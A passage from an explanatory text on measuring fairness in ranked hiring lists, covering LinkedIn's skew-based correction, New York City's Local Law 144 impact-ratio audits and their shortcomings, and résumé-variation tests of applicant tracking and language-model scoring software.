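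Values can also be small for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose an analyst calculates the gap between each item's share of attention and the share it deserves, then averages the gaps over 1,000 items. Because each set of shares adds up to 1, the average cannot exceed 0.002. A score of 0.001 looks almost perfect but is half the maximum.

These arithmetical problems arise whether a list ranks people or films, but results on how strongly measures correlate in recommendation data may not apply to hiring, where a list is often shorter and an employer may use it only once. Rampisela also compared measures for groups with measures for individuals, and here too one kind is a poor substitute for the other. In a list of twenty with logarithmic weights, the person in first place would get more than four times as much attention as the person in last place, however similar their qualifications, even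 if two groups in the list had equal average exposure.

### What a score can be compared with

The safest comparison is between two rankings of the same people, using the same measure and settings. If an employer tests two versions of its software on the same twenty applicants, the scale has the same limits for both, and a change in the exposure ratio reflects a change in the order. The employer should still report the direction of the change, because an unsigned measure can give similar values to two opposite rankings.

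Interpreting a single score requires reference points from the same list. Shuffling the applicants many times shows the scores chance would produce, and putting each group last in turn shows how far the measure can go in either direction.

Values from different measures cannot be compared. Values from one measure can be compared across lists with different lengths or proportions of protected people only if the analyst has shown that the scale stays the same. Pairwise parity allows such comparisons of the whole order, though it varies more by chance in short lists. If a vendor averages the exposure ratio over thousands of vacancies on its platform, an increase may mean that its software treats protected applicants better, or only that more people applied for each job.

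## Audits of hiring software and of language models that rank applicants, 2019 to 2026

People who audit real hiring software use only a few of these measures. Most count how many members of each group rank above one or more cut-offs, which requires only the ranking and each person's group.

### LinkedIn's candidate search

LinkedIn sells recruiters a search tool that ranks its members by how likely a search is to end in a successful hire. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe how the company measured and corrected the balance of men and women in the results. Their simplest measure is skew:

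skew at k = ln( group's share of the first k places ÷ group's target share )

Skew is 0 when a group has exactly its target share. Because of the logarithm, it is −0.69 at half the target and 0.69 at twice the target. If the target is the group's share of the pool, the ratio inside the brackets is the elift at cut-off k, so skew is the logarithm of the measure that the Pisa team used on credit records. Skew is undefined when a group is absent from the top k, as the protected group is from the first six places in the twenty-applicant list.

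MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group, and MaxSkew is the highest. In the first eight places of the twenty-applicant list, skew is −0.47 for the protected group and 0.22 for the comparison group, so MinSkew is −0.47. In the first fourteen places, MinSkew is −0.34, but this is the comparison group's skew. An auditor who reports only MinSkew therefore doesn't show which group is underrepresented.

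To cover the whole list, Geyik and colleagues use NDKL, a relative of Yang and Stoyanovich's rKL:

NDKL = (1 ÷ Z) × sum over positions i of ( divergence of the first i places from the target ÷ log₂(i + 1) )

NDKL uses the same divergence as rKL but calculates it at every position instead of every tenth one. Z is the sum of the weights, so NDKL is a weighted average, not a fraction of the worst possible value. For the twenty applicants, NDKL is 0.26, and the first six places account for 93% of that. No ranking can reach 0, because the first place always goes to a single group.

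LinkedIn also needed a simple yes/no condition, under which a ranking is representative if, at every position, each group holds at least its target share of the places so far, rounded down. With a target of 40%, the twenty-applicant list fails at the third place because it needs a protected applicant by then and has none. FA\*IR, corrected for twenty prefixes, would not require one until the sixth place. Geyik and colleagues preferred their condition to a significance test partly because it is easier to explain to recruiters.

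The program that corrects the results fills the places from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the program takes that group's highest-scoring candidate. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring candidate among the groups that have not yet reached their target share, rounded up. The target is the sex ratio among all members who match the recruiter's search. Geyik and colleagues argue that this achieves equal opportunity, but it does so only if everyone who matches the search is qualified. If some are not, the criterion it meets is closer to statistical parity among those who match.

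LinkedIn tested the program for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, showing the corrected rankings to a randomly chosen half of them.

| Result | Original ranking | Corrected ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the first 100 places | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages that recruiters sent | baseline | within 1% |
| Messages that candidates answered positively | baseline | within 1% |

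A MinSkew of −0.259 means that the under-represented sex held about 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means about 99%. These improvements are unsurprising, because the program enforces the proportions that the measures check. The message counts are more informative, because they suggest that the correction did not make the results less useful to recruiters. LinkedIn extended the correction to all recruiters. But the table does not separate messages to women from messages to men, so it does not show whether the new order changed whom recruiters contacted, let alone whom they hired.

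### New York City's median rule

LinkedIn chose its own measures, but New York City employers must use measures set by the city. Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids them to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The rule that gives the formulas for the city's measures took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, a page by the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law.

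For tools that score people, the rule replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate:

scoring rate = members of the group who score above the median of all applicants ÷ all members of the group

impact ratio = scoring rate of the group ÷ scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

An auditor can apply this rule to a ranking without the scores. If there are no ties, the people above the median are those in the top half of the list, so applying the rule means calculating the impact ratio at a cut-off of half the pool. In the twenty-applicant list, half of each group is in the top ten, so the impact ratio is 1. But a recruiter who interviews only the first six people will meet nobody from the protected group.

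Ties can make the impact ratio undefined. If 60% of applicants get the top mark of 5 out of 5, the median is also 5 and nobody scores above it, so every scoring rate is zero and the ratio is zero divided by zero.

The auditor has to calculate the ratios by sex, by ethnicity and by the two combined. The rule gives the invented example of an employer that scores applicants for "culture fit":

| Comparison | Lowest scoring rate | Highest scoring rate | Impact ratio |
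|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | women, 44.7% | men, 54.3% | 0.82 |
| Ethnicity | white, 37.5% | Hispanic, 64.2% | 0.58 |
| Sex and ethnicity combined | Asian women, 25% | Hispanic men, 75% | 0.33 |

The ratio falls as the groups get smaller, partly because small groups vary more by chance. The example has only 12 Asian women. If each had a 50% chance of scoring above the median, three or fewer would do so about 7% of the time. With 14 combined groups, one or two are likely to appear disadvantaged even if the tool is fair. The rule lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but it doesn't require a significance test.

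### Other cut-offs

An earlier draft of the rule compared the groups' average scores. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither version detects bias reliably. They work at Holistic AI, which carries out such audits. They say a score is fair only if the groups' selection rates are equal at every threshold, and that a comparison at the median checks only one.

In one of their examples, both groups' scores follow bell curves around 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. The groups have the same average and median, so either version of the rule gives a ratio of 1. But if the standard deviations are 6 and 14, for instance, an employer that interviews only people who score above 64 selects 16% of the group with the wider spread and 1% of the other, a ratio of 0.06.

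Filippi and colleagues also examined a recruitment company's data on 77,460 candidates. The company had trained ten models that scored people from 0 to 100, and it used a threshold of 50. Checking each model for sex and ethnicity gave 20 cases. The median rule and the company's threshold led to the same verdict under the four-fifths rule in 16 of them. In three of the other four, the ratio was below 0.8 with the company's threshold but not with the median rule, so the median rule made the software look better than it was.

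They propose two alternatives, which calculate the impact ratio at every possible cut-off. One is the average of those ratios, and the other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. At each cut-off, the group with the higher selection rate is the denominator. The twenty applicants then get these results:

| Measure | Protected group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Median rule | 1 | 1 |
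| Average impact ratio over all cut-offs | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Share of cut-offs with a ratio of at least 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

If 0.8 is the pass mark for both measures, as Filippi and colleagues tentatively suggest, the average shows a disadvantage only for the protected group, but the share of cut-offs shows a problem for both groups, at different points in the list. Both measures give an employer who interviews 19 of 20 applicants as much weight as one who interviews three, so Filippi and colleagues let the auditor weight each cut-off by how likely employers are to use it. If this employer is equally likely to interview any number of people from one to ten, and never interviews more, the protected group's average falls from 0.63 to 0.25.

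### What the published audits contain

Employers have published few audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use software to handle applications.

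A missing audit does not prove that an employer has broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers essentially decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out. The law may not cover a ranking tool if a recruiter reads down its list and then uses their own judgment, even though the ranking determined whose applications they read. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from the resulting problem that outsiders cannot tell an employer that ignores the law from one that the law does not cover.

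The published audits look more reassuring when a reader counts individual ratios than when a reader counts audits with a low ratio. In the 13 reports that *Null Compliance* examined, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are compatible, because an audit that covers two sexes, seven ethnic groups and their 14 combinations reports 23 ratios. If 4% of ratios were below 0.8 and the ratios varied independently, about 60% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from a comparison by sex alone.

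Missing data weakens both figures. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the sex or ethnicity of some applicants, and the rule requires the auditor to report their number but leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

lowest possible selection rate = known members selected ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

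highest possible selection rate = (known members selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the reported impact ratio for women is 0.9. If there are 20 more applicants whose sex is unknown, and all of them are women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.08, depending on how many of them the tool selected. Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure was 28% under the assumption that the unknown applicants had the same make-up as the known ones.

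Some audits also use data that reveal little about the employer. The law allows auditors to combine records from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide opposite disparities. If one employer interviews 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, and another interviews 10 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the combined ratio is 1 although each employer's is 0.5. Auditors may use test data when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used applicant scores from a random-number generator, so it could not measure how the tool treats applicants.

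Auditors disagreed even about how to calculate the impact ratio. The formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one that did. This was mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the denominator, for example after leaving out a small group. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rule also has a more basic gap, because it doesn't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. An auditor of a ranking could therefore measure either the order the software produced or the people the recruiter then chose from it.

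### Enforcement and the law in 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The department relied on public complaints, but the city's hotline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. Department staff reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

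The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. These changes concern whether employers publish a proper audit. They would not help an applicant whom the median rule misses, and the law does not require an employer to act on a low ratio.

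The law was still in use in November 2026, when *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) described New York City as requiring impact ratios. Earlier that year the city had passed Local Law 25, which requires it to study how automated employment tools affect employees (New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026)).

The city's audit rule takes its sex and ethnicity categories from the annual workforce report that the EEOC now proposes to end. If the report ends, the city may have to define the categories itself.

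### Changing details on résumés

Auditors under Local Law 144 normally need records of real applicants. Researchers who test language models often do without such records. They change a name or another personal detail on a résumé and check whether the model's response changes. Bertrand and Mullainathan used the same method on human employers.

Yashwant and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 as precedents. Wilson and Caliskan found that language models used to retrieve résumés reproduced many of the disparities by sex and race that researchers had documented in older hiring software. An and colleagues found that models' hiring decisions changed when only the race, ethnicity or sex associated with the applicant's name changed. The two studies tested different tasks, because a model that retrieves résumés compares many applicants with a job description, while a model that decides on one applicant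 at a time does not rank anyone.

In August 2026 Yashwant and colleagues proposed a way to run such tests automatically on applicant tracking systems, the software that employers use to store and sort applications. The researchers mostly work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model writes résumés without personal details, some of which suit the job and some of which do not.
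2. The model adds personal details to each résumé, producing one reference version and several variants that differ in signs of sex, North African origin, age, distance from the workplace, languages or disability.
3. A second program extracts the role, skills, education and similar information from each résumé, and a third scores how closely this matches the job description.
4. The software ranks all the résumés that carry the same variant against one another, and an analyst compares the result with the ranking of the reference versions.

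The researchers tried this on five jobs with 100 applicants each and nine variants. The reference version describes a young man with a French name who lives nearby, speaks only French and has no disability.

### Who stays in the top k

The central measure is retention, the share of people in the reference ranking's top k who are also in the variant's top k:

retention = people in the top k of both rankings ÷ k

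impact ratio = retention of the variant ÷ retention of the reference version

Yashwant and colleagues measured retention over the first ten places and compared error rates over the first fifteen. They set a pass mark for every measure, using the four-fifths rule for the impact ratio.

| Measure | Range across the nine variants | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Retention in the top ten | 0.84 to 0.92 | at least 0.80 |
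| Impact ratio, based on retention | 0.84 to 0.92 | at least 0.80 |
| Applicants who enter or leave the top ten | 1.6% to 3.2% | at most 5% |
| Average change in position, divided by ten | 0.43 to 0.53 | at most 0.50 |
| Gap in true positive rate, top fifteen | 0 to 0.04 | at most 0.10 |
| Suitable applicants in the top fifteen | 82% to 88% | at least 80% |

Only the average change in position missed its pass mark, and only for one variant, older women with a disability who live nearby, who moved by an average of 5.3 places in a list of 100. nDCG, a separate measure of ranking quality, was slightly too low for two variants and for the reference version. The researchers conclude that auditors should use several kinds of measure, since most of theirs detected nothing.

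The first three rows of the table contain the same information, so agreement among them is not independent evidence that the software is fair. The reference ranking keeps all of its own members by definition, so its retention is 1 and dividing by it changes nothing. One person enters the top ten for each person who leaves. With retention of 0.84 in lists of 100, an average of 1.6 people leave and 1.6 enter, which together make up 3.2% of applicants.

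The ratio also differs from the one in employment law. Every variant puts ten of the 100 applicants in the top ten, so the selection rate is always 10% and the ordinary impact ratio would always be 1. Retention measures how much the membership of the top ten changes. It can fall because the software treats some women worse than others, or because its scores fluctuate for reasons unrelated to sex.

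The fourth step has a more serious problem. Suppose the software takes ten points off every older applicant's score. When the analyst makes all 100 applicants older, they all lose ten points and their order stays the same, so retention is 1 and the software passes. In a real list with people of different ages, older applicants would drop below younger ones with the same qualifications. The analyst could detect this by changing only one applicant's details and ranking all 100 again, so the software could fail on a different measure.

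Yashwant and colleagues also report the average change in score, which does not have this limitation. It was positive for all nine variants, but at most 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within their tolerance. The variant that moved too far in the rankings, older women with a disability, had the largest increase, so the test provides no evidence of an overall penalty for this variant.

The comparison of error rates measures whether suitable people stay near the top. The published figures are consistent with ten suitable applicants per job, or 50 in all, so the largest gap in true positive rate, 0.04, amounts to two people. Because each job has 15 places, every additional suitable person displaces an unsuitable one, so the true and false positive rates cannot vary independently. The suitability labels are also artificial, because the researchers assigned them by a fixed pattern instead of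 asking recruiters.

### What changing a résumé detects

This kind of test checks for direct discrimination. It resembles situation testing, except that the analyst creates similar applicants instead of searching for them. The test needs no record of who did the job well, and an employer can run it before using the software on anyone.

Yashwant and colleagues write that each résumé variant changes a single characteristic, but their nine variants each change two to four of the five characteristics they list. If one change helps an applicant and another hurts, the effects can cancel out, and a large effect can't be traced to one characteristic. A language model also rewrote each résumé to add the details, so some applicants may have moved in the rankings because the wording changed. Rewriting the reference résumés without changing any personal details would show how far applicants move from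 rewording alone. Without that check, nobody can tell how much of the movement is a response to age, sex or disability.

Audit results also depend on the software tested. The program that Yashwant and colleagues tested extracts skills and experience before scoring applicants, and the fields they list do not include name, age or address. Software that reads the whole résumé may react more strongly to these details. If a language model does the scoring, the researchers recommend using a model from a different family to write the résumés, because a model may give higher scores to text in its own style.

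Even a well-designed test that changes the name on a résumé cannot measure indirect discrimination. If software favours people without career breaks, and more women than men have taken one, it will rank women lower on average. Changing the name does not remove the career break, so the applicant's position may not change.

Changing each person's group in the twenty-applicant list might move nobody, for instance if the software ranks people only by years of experience. The software would pass the test perfectly, but the first six places would still include no protected applicants. However, changing one person's details at a time could reveal a penalty on a better-qualified group even when selection rates are equal.
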